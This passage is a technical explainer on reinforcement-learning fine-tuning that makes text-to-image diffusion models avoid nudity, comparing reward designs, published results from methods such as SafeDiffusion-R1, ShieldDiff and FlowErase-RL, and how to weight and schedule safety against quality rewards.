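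The winner also depends on α. With the numbers above, the nude would still win if α were below 0.13, and the meadow would win if α were above 2.3. Kumar and colleagues chose 0.5 by trying several values and comparing nudity rates on validation prompts. They also plot how far prompt vectors move toward safety as α increases. Safe and unsafe prompts remain distinguishable after the shift, but adding more of v always increases similarity to v, so the movement itself is guaranteed and is weak evidence of how α affects a trained generator.

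The paper is inconsistent about when the shift applies. In its equations, the shift applies only to prompts that fail the test, and Kumar and colleagues describe the method the same way on their project page, but in the paper's pseudocode it applies to every prompt. If it applies to every prompt, a picture for a harmless request such as "swimmers at a pool" gets a higher reward the closer it is to the safe anchors, so the generator may learn to cover the swimmers up. If the shift is conditional and the prompt passes the test, only the ordinary preference score counts.

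### The training run

Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with GRPO on about 1,900 nudity prompts and more than 7,100 compositional prompts. xAI's chatbot Grok wrote the nudity prompts, which describe both men and women. The compositional prompts came from the Flow-GRPO experiments and specify the number, position and color of objects. Training updated a LoRA adapter with about 2.4 million parameters, less than 0.3% of the model's total, and took about 72 GPU-hours on AMD MI210s. The clip range was 0.0001, as in DDPO, and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.5.

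The images in each group start from the same noise, so they differ only because of the noise the sampler adds during denoising. The updates skip the first ten of the 50 steps, which are the noisiest. This is surprising because removing nudity depends mostly on the early steps, but those steps change too, since all the steps share the same weights.

The main text gives the group size as both 4 and 16. According to the appendix, the main experiments used 16 and the ablations, which compare variants of the method, used 4. If so, the comparison of rewards below used smaller groups than the main results, and its figures may be somewhat different with groups of 16.

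### Comparing the rewards

Kumar and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several other rewards. One is the CLIP score multiplied by −1, which they used with unsafe prompts only. Another rewards images for matching harmless prompts and penalizes them for matching unsafe ones. They call it SafeCLIP, after a version of CLIP designed to remove NSFW concepts. The last column of the table shows NudeNet's average unsafe score on nudity prompts, from 0 to 1.

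| Reward | Harmless prompts | Unsafe prompts | CLIP score | FID | Mean unsafe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 27.07 | 90.91 | 0.99 |
| Negated CLIP | 0 | 1,500 | 23.31 | 167.49 | 0.018 |
| SafeCLIP | 2,000 | 1,900 | 28.41 | 91.84 | 0.700 |
| SafeCLIP | 7,000 | 1,900 | 28.76 | 99.59 | 0.246 |
| SafeCLIP | 100,000 | 1,900 | 28.23 | 93.27 | 0.816 |
| SafeCLIP with LLaVA penalty | 7,000 | 1,900 | 28.44 | 103.40 | 0.151 |
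| Shifted target | 7,000 | 1,900 | 28.74 | 98.52 | 0.002 |

Negating the CLIP score almost eliminated nudity, but the generator's pictures became blurred and lost their structure and natural colors, even on harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the generator had learned to make images that match no text at all, as the garden example would suggest.

The shifted target removed more nudity than any other reward, and its FID was close to SafeCLIP's with the same number of prompts. That FID was still about 8 points higher than the original model's. The near-zero unsafe score also comes from a favorable test, since Grok wrote the nudity prompts for both training and evaluation.

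The three SafeCLIP runs show no simple relationship between the number of harmless prompts and safety. In the run with 100,000 harmless prompts, unsafe ones make up less than 2% of the mix, which could explain why so much nudity remained. But a small share of unsafe prompts doesn't explain why the run with 2,000 harmless prompts, where about half the mix was unsafe, did so much worse than the run with 7,000. The type of harmless prompt may have mattered, or the results may vary from run to run. The paper's description of the largest run is also unclear, because the appendix calls it "positive-only" but the table lists 1,900 unsafe prompts.

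The LLaVA penalty subtracts 5 from the reward of any image that LLaVA judges to match an unsafe description. It reduced the mean unsafe score by about 40%, from 0.246 to 0.151, but FID rose by about 4 points and some images became distorted. Kumar and colleagues attribute the damage partly to the penalty being non-differentiable, but that can't be the reason, since GRPO never differentiates the reward. The size of the penalty is a more likely cause. Suppose four images have alignment rewards of 0.26, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.20, and LLaVA wrongly flags the second, reducing its reward to −4.75. After normalization, the flagged image has an advantage of −1.73 and the other three have 0.59, 0.58 and 0.56, so the differences in alignment almost vanish and the mistake dominates the update. If LLaVA flags all four images, normalization cancels the penalty.

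A penalty of 0.1 or 0.2 would have been closer to the scale of the alignment score, and a continuous score from the vision-language model might have worked even better. The experiment therefore shows that a crude verdict from an older model can add some safety signal, but it doesn't show how well a vision-language judge can work as a reward.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the effect of the shifted target depends on the sampler. They generated images for 2,258 nudity prompts with nine samplers, only some of which add noise at each step. By epoch 300, the mean unsafe score was close to zero with all nine. Without the shift, it stayed above 0.6. A user therefore can't bring the nudity back just by choosing a different sampler.

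### Results on the standard benchmarks

The table compares the original model with the main version of SafeDiffusion-R1 and with an "unsafe-anchor" variant, which has no real safe anchors. The body-part counts are NudeNet detections at a threshold of 0.6 in images generated from the I2P prompts. The percentages below them are the shares of I2P images that Q16 classified as inappropriate.

| Measure | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Main version | Unsafe-anchor variant |
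|---|---|---|---|
| All NudeNet detections | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| Female breasts, genitals and buttocks | 258 | 3 | 3 |
| Male chests | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| Armpits, bellies and feet | 342 | 27 | 12 |
| Q16, overall | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |
| Q16, sexual | 60.2% | 11.60% | 27.18% |
| Q16, shocking | 59.5% | 14.60% | 26.17% |
| Q16, self-harm | 47.9% | 15.86% | 36.83% |
| Q16, violence | 46.3% | 17.33% | 32.01% |
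| Q16, hate | 44.2% | 16.02% | 30.74% |
| Q16, illegal activity | 40.0% | 26.00% | 40.44% |
| Q16, harassment | 37.5% | 25.12% | 39.56% |
| GenEval | 42.08% | 47.83% | – |
| FID on COCO | 37.35 | 52.28 | 48.50 |

The main version of SafeDiffusion-R1 reduced detections from 646 to 31, and only three of the 31 were female breasts, genitals or buttocks. The model of Vysotskyi and colleagues had 40 detections, 26 of which were of those parts. The experiments started from different baseline counts, but SafeDiffusion-R1 looks considerably stronger by this narrower measure than by total detections.

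The Q16 results are more surprising, because the rate fell in every category even though the training prompts included nothing about violence, self-harm or hate. The safe anchors may partly explain this, since they mention violence, gore and weapons as well as nudity. The generator may also have shifted toward bland, pleasant pictures in general. Q16 and HPSv2 are both based on CLIP, so Q16 may miss some of the same unsafe images as the reward.

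The best earlier Q16 result that Kumar and colleagues list is 19.82%, for Safe-DPO, which trains on fixed preference pairs. The five category rates listed for Safe-DPO are all higher than that, so the overall figure was probably calculated differently and may not show that online training gained little.

The 5.75-point gain on GenEval needs similar caution because the 7,100 compositional training prompts resemble GenEval's own. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from test prompts asking for two objects, on which accuracy rose from 39.65% to 61.36%, while counting became slightly worse. A version trained only on nudity prompts scored 44.12%, about 2 points above the original model. The safety training therefore did not damage compositional ability, but most of the gain came from training on the compositional prompts.

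FID on COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday photographs, rose from 37.35 to 52.28. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated images and interpret it as a change in style, not necessarily a loss of quality. CLIP score barely moved, from 0.313 to 0.311, which gives their reading some support. Still, ESD and UCE, two methods that edit the model's weights without reinforcement learning, raised FID only to 40.73 and 37.41. The preference model behind the reward may be one cause of the larger rise, since the polished pictures that people prefer may look less like ordinary photographs.

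### A lower nudity count from a narrower reward

In the unsafe-anchor variant, Kumar and colleagues replaced the safe anchors with a text containing only a period. The safety direction then points away from pornography but not toward anything in particular.

This variant has the lowest total NudeNet count in the paper, with 15 detections against 31 for the main version. But NudeNet found the same number of female breasts, genitals and buttocks in both models' images, so nearly all of the difference is in armpits, bellies and feet. The variant's Q16 rate is almost twice the main version's, and for harassment and illegal activity it is slightly worse than the original model. A trainer who chose between the two by the nudity count alone would pick the less safe model overall.

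A reward that penalizes only sexual content does not train the generator to avoid other harms. The comparison suggests that a few general phrases describing a safe picture can help with harms that the training prompts don't cover, but it included only one model of each kind.

It is unclear which anchor phrases produced the main results. According to the paper's appendix, the main experiments used the five safe and three unsafe anchors, but Kumar and colleagues list 25 safe and 20 unsafe anchors for the main model on its download page. The paper also reports that a run with a larger, more varied set of anchors collapsed to a GenEval score of 10.8, which is hard to reconcile with the download page's figure of 47.83% for the larger set. The abstract and the download page both give 18.07% and 15 detections together, but in the paper's tables no single model achieved both.

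### Mixing benign, borderline and unsafe prompts

GRPO normalizes rewards within each prompt's group, so a group of explicit images doesn't get a larger update just because its rewards are lower or more spread out. Kumar and colleagues consider this essential because unsafe prompts would otherwise dominate training. It also means that each type of prompt influences training roughly in proportion to its share of the mix. In their main run, about 21% of the prompts were unsafe.

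Whether a trainer can safely leave out benign prompts depends on the reward for unsafe ones. Training with the negated CLIP score and no benign prompts destroyed the generator. SafeCLIP, which also penalizes matching unsafe prompts, did far less damage in a run that included benign prompts. The comparison is not exact, because the two runs used different versions of CLIP and slightly different numbers of unsafe prompts. With the shifted target, the version trained only on nudity prompts kept its GenEval score. Its reward still favored pictures that matched the rest of the prompt, so even the unsafe prompts trained the generator to follow instructions. A reward for safety alone does not do this, and Vysotskyi and colleagues' models, trained without benign prompts, became worse at drawing objects they were not meant to forget.

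Adding benign prompts is not enough if the reward measures only safety. Every image generated for "a red car next to a bench" is safe, so GRPO would mostly amplify classifier noise. These prompts need a reward that measures something useful, such as text alignment, which doesn't conflict with safety on them.

Images for borderline prompts, such as requests for swimwear, breastfeeding, medical illustrations and classical sculpture, are harder to reward because the right answer depends on the policy. If the training set contains only requests for explicit images and harmless objects, the generator never learns where the boundary lies. It might learn to avoid nudity by avoiding bare skin, or by leaving out people altogether.

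Vysotskyi and colleagues included borderline prompts, taking their captions from a dataset with five categories of images: drawings, neutral photographs, suggestive photographs, pornography and sexually explicit anime. But if the reward measures only safety, an acceptable picture of a person in a swimsuit still earns less than one of a person in a coat whenever the classifier scores the coat picture as even slightly safer. Borderline prompts can train the generator to preserve acceptable content only if the reward stops rising once an image is safe enough, or if it also increases with how well the image follows the prompt.

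In SafeDiffusion-R1's conditional version, borderline prompts fall near the point where the shift switches on. A prompt for a woman in a bikini might have a test score of 0.01, and the method would reward the bikini as requested. A slight rewording might change the score to −0.01 and trigger the full shift. Training would then push the generator toward conflicting results for two nearly identical prompts. A trainer could soften the switch by letting α grow gradually as the score falls below zero. *ForceForget* addresses the same problem with a small add-on, trained by reinforcement learning, that changes how the generator interprets the text to remove harmful meanings without suppressing every sensitive concept.

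The unsafe prompts should vary in how openly they ask for unsafe content. Grok's prompts name nudity directly, but SafeDiffusion-R1's test for unsafe prompts could miss a merely suggestive I2P prompt, and the conditional version would then reward a nude image for matching the prompt. One remedy is to train on some I2P prompts and test on the rest. Han and Lee used 200 I2P prompts from each of seven categories of harm and balanced them with 1,400 ordinary captions from COCO, although they trained a controller and left the generator unchanged.

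Kumar and colleagues also tried a broader mix of more than 30,000 prompts covering several kinds of harm, from a dataset built for Safe-DPO. They describe this run as the best compromise between safety and usefulness, with a GenEval score of 48.8 and a nudity rate of 0.5%. The main version scored only about a point lower on GenEval with less than a third as many prompts.

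## Setting weights for safety, text alignment and aesthetics

A trainer who wants pictures that are safe, match their prompts and look good can score each quality separately and combine the scores in a weighted sum:

R = a·aesthetic + c·alignment − s·unsafe

The trainer chooses the weights a, c and s before training. When Han and Lee train their controller, they score finished images with a weighted sum of the LAION aesthetic predictor's score, the CLIP score and their combined unsafe score. These scores have different units, so equal weights do not give the three qualities equal influence.

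### A worked example

Suppose a GRPO group contains these two images:

| Image | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | Unsafe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| B | 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

With a = c = 1, image A gets 0.50 more reward than B for aesthetics and 0.06 more for matching the prompt, while B gets 0.85s more for safety. B therefore has the higher reward only if s exceeds 0.56/0.85, or about 0.66. Nearly all of this threshold comes from the difference in aesthetic scores, so doubling a would raise it to 1.25, while doubling c would raise it only to 0.73.

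Yet the difference in CLIP score is arguably the larger of the two. Half a point is modest on an aesthetic scale that runs from 1 to 10, whereas CLIP scores for real prompts lie close together. When Han and colleagues compared several safety methods on everyday captions, the unlearning method SalUn had a CLIP score only 0.03 below the original model's, even though it lost a considerable amount of text alignment.

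Many papers multiply CLIP scores by 100. Scores of 0.32 and 0.26 then become 32 and 26, and B would need an s above 7.6. Weights copied from another paper therefore only work if the trainer also copies the scale of every score.

Dividing each score by its typical spread gives a better starting point. Before reinforcement learning starts, the trainer generates images with the model, measures the standard deviation of each score, and divides by it from then on. The reward is still a weighted sum of the raw scores, but with more sensible weights. If the standard deviations were 0.5 for aesthetics, 0.03 for CLIP score and 0.35 for the unsafe score, A would lead by 1 unit for aesthetics and 2 for alignment, and B would lead by 2.4 for safety. B would then need an s above 1.24 to score higher overall, and alignment would account for two-thirds of that figure.

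### Standardizing each reward or standardizing the sum

If the trainer adds the scores first, GRPO standardizes only the total, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *GDPO* (2026) proposes standardizing each reward within the group before adding them, then standardizing the result once more over the whole batch so that extra rewards don't enlarge the updates. *Decomposer* (2026), which applies the method to a music model, writes the middle step with weights:

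A_i = Σ_k w_k (r_{k,i} − μ_k) / (σ_k + ε)

Here r_{k,i} is image i's score on reward k, μ_k and σ_k are the group's mean and standard deviation for that reward, w_k is that reward's weight, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The table adds two images to the example. Images 1 and 3 are explicit, and images 2 and 4 are not. The last three columns give the advantages with a = c = 1, before GDPO's final step.

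| Image | Aesthetic | CLIP | Unsafe | Sum standardized, s = 1 | Each standardized, s = 1 | Each standardized, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.32 | 0.90 | −1.12 | 0.75 | −1.37 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.55 | −0.98 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 0.91 | −0.96 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.78 | −0.67 | 1.20 |

When GRPO standardizes the sum, image 3, which is explicit, gets the highest advantage because it is the most attractive. Standardizing also magnifies scoring errors because it divides by the standard deviation of the sums, which is only 0.17, compared with 0.43 for the aesthetic scores and 0.40 for the unsafe scores. If the classifier had given image 2 an unsafe score of 0.15 instead of 0.05, its advantage would have fallen from 0.55 to 0.12. The sums vary so little because the attractive images here are the unsafe ones, so the differences in the two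 scores largely cancel. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) identifies this cancellation as one of two reasons why training on summed rewards can become unstable. The other is that the reward with the largest scale dominates. Both are likely on unsafe prompts, where the highest-quality images are often not the safest.

Standardizing each reward separately removes the effect of scale, but the weights still have to be chosen. With equal weights, both explicit images have positive advantages, because they score higher on aesthetics and alignment, which together outweigh safety. In this group, the safety weight s has to exceed about 1.9 before both clothed images rank above both explicit ones. Someone training with two quality rewards and one safety reward can therefore expect to need a safety weight well above 1.

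*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, gives another argument for standardizing rewards separately. If GRPO standardizes the sum, any two images with the same sum get the same advantage, even if their individual rewards differ. At s = 0.66, for example, images A and B would get the same advantage. Separate standardization generally breaks such ties. However, within any one group it is still a weighted sum, with each reward's weight divided by that reward's standard deviation in the group, so other pairs of images will tie instead. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly objects that GDPO is still an implicit weighting, in which conflicting rewards can interfere with one another.

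Separate standardization can also amplify classifier noise on benign prompts, just as GRPO does with a single safety reward. If one of four safe images has an unsafe score 0.01 above the others, its standardized safety score is −1.73, and a weight of 3 turns this into a penalty of 5.2. In a raw sum, such a small difference would be negligible next to the aesthetic scores. The trainer can avoid this by setting a minimum of, say, 0.05 for the standard deviation of the unsafe scores, which would reduce the penalty to 0.45.

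### When every image is equally unsafe

If all four images have an unsafe score of 0.95, each loses 0.95s, where s is the safety weight. Subtracting the group's mean cancels this loss, so even a weight of 1,000 would have no effect. With raw scores, the update then depends almost entirely on aesthetics, because the differences in CLIP score are so small, and the generator learns to draw more attractive nudes. Standardizing each reward separately would give alignment as much influence as aesthetics, but when the prompt is explicit, the image that matches it better is often the more explicit one.

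The simplest remedy is to skip any group in which every image has an unsafe score of at least some limit, such as 0.5. This prevents the harmful update, but the generator learns nothing about those prompts. If the scores differ slightly, say from 0.95 to 0.99, the trainer can instead convert them to log-odds, capped only at the safe end so that differences among the worst images still affect the reward.

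### ShieldDiff: nudity against text alignment

ShieldDiff, by Han and colleagues, is an early experiment with a combined safety and alignment reward. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO on four Nvidia V100 GPUs, training only a LoRA add-on. NudeNet supplied the safety part of the reward. Five of its classes counted as unsafe: exposed buttocks, female breasts, female genitals, male genitals and anus. Each had its own factor, depending on how much nudity it reveals. Bellies, armpits, feet and male chests carried no penalty.

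The other part of the reward was the CLIP score, which Han and colleagues added to preserve the model's ability to generate benign images. When they trained with the nudity reward alone, the model lost some image quality and text alignment. They show this loss in sample images but do not measure it. The paper's main text does not give the factors for the five classes or the weight of the CLIP score, so other researchers cannot reproduce the balance exactly.

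The table compares ShieldDiff with other methods. The I2P columns cover the 931 sexual prompts in the I2P benchmark, and the COCO columns cover 30,000 everyday captions. "Nudity removal" is the percentage of I2P images in which NudeNet found none of the five classes. SLD (Max) is the strongest version of Safe Latent Diffusion, and SafeGen trains the generator to produce a mosaic in place of nudity.

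| Method | Nudity removal, I2P (%) | CLIP, I2P | CLIP, COCO | Aesthetic, COCO | FID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | 27.28 | 26.39 | 4.683 | 19.585 |
| ShieldDiff | 97.8 | 26.05 | 26.25 | 4.915 | 24.625 |
| ESD | 99.14 | 24.39 | 25.09 | 4.651 | 21.218 |
| SalUn | 100 | 19.07 | 23.37 | 4.647 | 38.171 |
| Selective Amnesia | 91.93 | 23.50 | 25.91 | 4.823 | 29.520 |
| SLD (Max) | 97.1 | 22.64 | 23.61 | 4.740 | 36.017 |
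| SafeGen | 83.3 | 24.18 | 26.37 | 4.649 | 20.638 |

ShieldDiff kept nearly all of the original model's text alignment on everyday captions, with a CLIP score of 26.25 compared with the original's 26.39. FID rose by about 5 points, so its pictures resembled the reference photographs less. The aesthetic score rose from 4.683 to 4.915, although the reward had no aesthetic term. A trainer might therefore set the aesthetic weight a to zero at first, monitor the aesthetic score, and add the term only if that score falls.

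The 97.8% figure is less impressive than it looks. Han and colleagues do not report how many of the original model's images were already free of nudity, so the figure does not show how much training reduced it. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) points out that many I2P prompts often produce no unsafe image, so the original number may be large. NudeNet also supplied both the reward and the measurement, so if the model learned to generate nudity that NudeNet misses, those images would be counted as safe. And if each prompt produced one image, the lead over SLD (Max) is about 20 flagged images against 27, which could easily be due to chance. The advantage over SLD (Max) in text alignment is much more convincing.

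Han and colleagues also tested ShieldDiff against SneakyPrompt, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to search for prompts that evade safeguards. NudeNet flagged 3.3% of the images from ShieldDiff, 6.8% of those from SLD (Max) and 18.7% of those from SafeGen. The researchers inspected the flagged ShieldDiff images by eye and found that all were false positives.

ShieldDiff did much worse when the user supplied a nude picture as a starting point, because its reward had taught it to avoid introducing nudity but not to remove nudity that was already there. Han and colleagues generated 800 such pictures with Stable Diffusion and used each as the input for five new images. NudeNet's confidence scores for the unsafe classes added up to an average of 1.29 per image for ShieldDiff, compared with 0.033 on the I2P prompts. With the same nude inputs, SafeGen averaged 1.46 and ESD averaged 1.56.

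### Why a low CLIP score is no sign of safety

Some earlier work treated a low CLIP score on unsafe prompts as evidence that a method had removed the nudity, because a picture without nudity should match a request for nudity less well. Han and colleagues object that a meaningless picture can also score low. In one of their examples, a mosaic from SafeGen scores 23.98, while ShieldDiff's picture for the same prompt contains no nudity and scores 32.34. SalUn's score of 19.07 on I2P is the lowest in the table, partly because it often drew a random clothed person regardless of the prompt.

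A trainer who treats a falling CLIP score on unsafe prompts as progress will tend to set the text-alignment weight c too low, and may end up with a generator that ignores its prompts. But an explicit image can also earn a high CLIP score on these prompts, so a high score doesn't prove success. CLIP score is easiest to interpret on benign prompts.

For unsafe prompts, Han and colleagues propose multiplying the CLIP score by 1 minus NudeNet's highest confidence for an unsafe class. If we take the unsafe scores in the worked example as these confidences, image A gets 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.032 and image B gets 0.95 × 0.26 = 0.247. ShieldDiff has the best average on this measure for the I2P and DiffusionDB prompts, but it comes fourth of six on a list of extremely explicit keywords. When a method removes nearly all nudity, the measure nearly equals the CLIP score. On I2P, for example, SalUn averages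 19.02 on the measure and has a CLIP score of 19.07.

### Does rewarding quality alone make a generator less safe?

Rewarding human preference or aesthetics may well push a generator toward unsafe images. When models of human preference distinguished between the two images in an MJ-Bench safety pair, they usually favored the unsafe one. The aesthetic predictor may add to the problem because, as Han and colleagues note, the images it rates highest are mostly artworks. A generator trained for aesthetics could therefore drift toward painted nudity, which many safety classifiers miss.

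However, none of this measures how often a generator produces unsafe images before and after such training. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) warns in its impact statement that preference training can amplify a reward model's biases and lead to stereotyped or discriminatory images, but this is not an experimental result.

*Safety Alignment Backfires* provides somewhat closer evidence, reporting that even minimal ordinary fine-tuning can undo a model's earlier safety training. In a random sample of 100 images, a few changed from unsafe to safe, but considerably more changed from safe to unsafe. FLUX.1 showed a similar effect with a harmless concept. After training on pictures without signatures or text, it put signatures in 25% of its images, up from 3%. This suggests that training can bring back a suppressed concept without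 rewarding it. But these models learned from a fixed set of pictures, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning with an aesthetic or preference reward.

An easy, direct experiment would be to set the safety weight s to zero, train on the two quality rewards alone, and use a detector that wasn't used in training to count unsafe images before and after.

### Reward mixes in recent generators

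Several companies have described the rewards they used for general-purpose image generators: ByteDance in *MammothModa2* (2025), Tencent in *WeLM-Image* (2026) and JD in *JoyAI-Image* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026). The table covers their training on text-to-image generation.

| Generator | Rewards | How the rewards are combined | Safety reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MammothModa2 | Human preference, aesthetics, correct lettering, overall quality, GenEval, text alignment | Weighted sum, with normalization and clipping | None |
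| JoyAI-Image | Aesthetics, text alignment | One total, standardized within the group | None |
| WeLM-Image | Text alignment, aesthetics, text rendering, naturalness | Each standardized within the group, as in GDPO | None |

None of the three uses a safety reward. JoyAI-Image and WeLM-Image address safety earlier, by excluding NSFW pictures from their training data. Their recipes therefore don't show how large a safety weight should be, but they contain useful evidence about combining rewards.

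*MammothModa2* compares training on one reward with training on a mixture, using pictures generated from a prompt for an ambulance with lettering on its side. With a reward for correct lettering alone, the words became legible within 20 to 40 steps, but by steps 80 to 100 the generator had enlarged the side panel unrealistically and distorted the scene. With a human preference reward alone, the pictures became overloaded with detail. The mixture produced correct lettering on a realistic ambulance and improved about as quickly. This informal comparison suggests that each reward can limit the side effects of the others, but only for qualities that some reward measures. If no reward in the mixture penalizes nudity, adding more rewards of the same kind won't help.

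*WeLM-Image* sorts prompts into categories before training and weights the rewards differently for each. It gives more weight to text rendering on typography prompts, and to aesthetics and freedom from deformities on portraits. The same approach would suit safety training, with a large s on unsafe prompts and a small s on benign ones.

For image editing, WeLM-Image multiplies rewards instead of only adding them:

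r = r_P (0.4 + 0.4 r_C + 0.2 r_Q)

Here r_P measures how well the edit follows the instruction, r_C whether the rest of the picture stayed the same, and r_Q visual quality, each from 0 to 1. An edit with r_P = 0.1 can score at most 0.1, even if r_C and r_Q are perfect. JoyAI-Image's editing reward follows the same principle. Song and colleagues adopted it because a model could otherwise score well on consistency while ignoring the instruction.

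A trainer could use safety as the multiplier in the same way. With the reward (1 − unsafe) × aesthetic/10, image A from the worked example gets 0.06 and image B gets 0.52. Even a perfect aesthetic score would raise A only to 0.10, so a high aesthetic score could not compensate for explicit content, and the trainer would not need to choose s. But this design doesn't help when all the images in a group are equally unsafe. If every image has an unsafe score of 0.95, the multiplier is 0.05 for all of them, and GRPO cancels that shared factor when it divides by the standard deviation, so aesthetics would again determine the update.

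### Running a weight sweep

No formula gives the right weights in advance, because they depend on the generator, the judge and the prompts. The usual approach is a sweep, in which the trainer repeats the same run with different weights and compares the results. With GRPO, only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all three also doubles the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. The trainer can therefore fix a and c and vary only s:

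1. Generate several images for each of a few hundred training prompts with the untrained model, and store all three scores for each image.
2. Rescale each score by its standard deviation, and fix the rule for standardizing within groups.
3. Calculate the advantages of the stored images for many values of s. For each value, count how often the top-ranked image is safe in groups that contain both safe and unsafe images. Values that usually favor an unsafe image are not worth a training run.
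4. Train with about five of the remaining values, each roughly double the last, and add a run with s = 0. Keep the prompts, judge and number of images the same.
5. Repeat each run with two or three random seeds, and save the model at regular intervals.
6. Test every saved model on prompts it did not train on. Measure the rate of unsafe images on unsafe prompts with a held-out detector, and measure CLIP score, aesthetic score and FID on benign prompts.

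The third step takes almost no compute because it reuses stored scores. WeLM-Image similarly used images from the untrained model to select prompts, keeping only those whose rewards were neither too high nor too low and varied enough to be informative. The run with s = 0 provides the missing test of whether quality rewards alone make a generator less safe.

Testing six values of s with three seeds each requires 18 runs. Vysotskyi and colleagues needed two to five hours on one H100 per run, so at that speed the sweep would take 36 to 90 GPU-hours. SafeDiffusion-R1 needed 72 GPU-hours per run, which would bring the sweep to about 1,300 GPU-hours. Someone with a slower setup might first use shorter runs to narrow the range of s.

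The table shows what a sweep might find. The numbers are invented, and each unsafe rate comes from 1,000 images.

| s | Unsafe images (%) | CLIP, benign prompts | Aesthetic, benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.0 | 26.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 22.0 | 26.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 26.5 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 25.4 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 4.6 |

To see the trade-off, the trainer plots the unsafe rate against the CLIP score, with one point for each run, and makes a second plot for the aesthetic score. The trainer can discard any model that is worse than another on every measure, as the model with s = 8 is compared with s = 4. Among the rest, the trainer looks for the point where further gains in safety become small relative to the losses in the other scores. Raising s from 0 to 2 lowers the unsafe rate by 31 percentage points and the CLIP score by 0.3. Raising it from 2 to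 4 lowers the unsafe rate by only another 0.5 percentage points and the CLIP score by another 0.9. With 1,000 images per model, the standard error of the difference in unsafe rate is about 0.7 percentage points, so this last gain in safety may not be real.

The best compromise may still be too unsafe for its purpose. A trainer with a fixed limit, such as 1% unsafe images, should choose the model with the best quality among those that meet it. No model in the table meets the 1% limit, and the unsafe rate has stopped falling, so a larger s is unlikely to help. A better judge or a wider range of unsafe prompts is more likely to help.

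The curve may also contain a gap. The choice between an explicit image and a clothed one can flip at a particular weight, as it does at 0.66 in the worked example. If many prompts flip at nearly the same weight, the unsafe rate will drop suddenly between two neighboring runs. The trainer can try weights between those two, but if the gap remains, no fixed weight will reliably produce a result inside it.

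## Changing the balance during training

A weight that works well in the middle of a training run can be wrong at the beginning and the end, because the share of groups that contain both safe and unsafe images changes. Suppose GRPO draws four images for each explicit prompt. If 5% of the generator's images are safe, about 19% of the groups contain both kinds. That share rises to 88% when half the images are safe, then falls to 8% when 98% are.

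Early in training, most groups contain only unsafe images, and the differences in safety between them are small. Without a large safety weight, larger differences in quality would outweigh them. Near the end, most groups contain only safe images, and the same weight mainly amplifies classifier noise. The trainer can measure safety during training and adjust the balance to match. Scheduling the change in advance would require guessing when the generator will become safe.

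### Alternating between two rewards

*FlowErase-RL*, from May 2026, uses two rewards to remove nudity from FLUX.1 Schnell. One is for removing the unwanted concept and the other is for keeping the generator's other abilities, and the method changes how often training uses each.

The erasure reward applies to nudity prompts. It combines the two scores of the detector NSFW-Detection-DL with the image's CLIP similarity to a nudity-free version of the prompt:

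r_erase = neutral − 2·sensitive + CLIP(image, clean prompt)

Equation 6 of the paper has a misprint that puts the Neutral score in both detector terms. With these weights, the printed version would equal the negative of the Neutral score, so it would reward unsafe images. The next equation has the correct form.

If the two detector scores add up to 1 and p is the Sensitive score, the detector part of the reward is 1 − 3p. This part can differ by up to 3 between two images, while their CLIP similarities usually differ by a few hundredths. The CLIP term therefore matters mainly between images that are about equally safe.

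The retention reward applies to harmless prompts, some written by GPT-4 and some taken from COCO. Each comes with a reference image:

r_retain = CLIP(image, prompt) − 0.5·(1 − cos(image, reference))

The second term is a drift penalty, which grows as the new image moves away from the reference in CLIP's shared space. For example, an image with a CLIP similarity of 0.30 to its prompt and 0.80 to the reference gets a reward of 0.20. Another image matches the prompt slightly better, at 0.32, but its similarity to the reference is only 0.70, so its reward is 0.17.

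Each batch uses one of the two rewards, chosen at random. The probability of choosing retention is ρ. GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, and all the images in a group have the same kind of reward, so the balance between the two rewards depends on ρ rather than on their scales.

### How the switching rule works

After each epoch, meaning one round of training, the rule updates a moving average of the erasure reward:

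m_new = 0.9·m_old + 0.1·(this epoch's average erasure reward)

If m is at least 0.7, ρ rises by 0.05. If m is below 0.4, ρ falls by 0.05. Otherwise, ρ stays the same. It always remains between a set minimum and maximum.

The table shows an invented run that starts with m = 0.35 and ρ = 0.30. The erasure reward is 1.10 from epoch 3 to epoch 9, then drops to 0.30 and stays there.

| Epoch | Average erasure reward | Moving average m | ρ for the next epoch |
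|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.428 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.495 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1.10 | 0.703 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.743 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 1.10 | 0.778 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.731 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.687 | 0.45 |
| 24 | 0.30 | 0.398 | 0.40 |

Erasure is weak at first and gets more of the batches. Once the moving average passes 0.7, retention gets more. The rule reacts slowly when safety gets worse. The reward collapses in epoch 10, but the share of retention batches still rises in that epoch and doesn't start to fall until epoch 24. With a smoothing coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.9 in the moving average, the share would have started to fall after epoch 12. *FlowErase-RL* uses 0.9 to reduce the influence of chance, and because frequent changes of ρ could weaken erasure.

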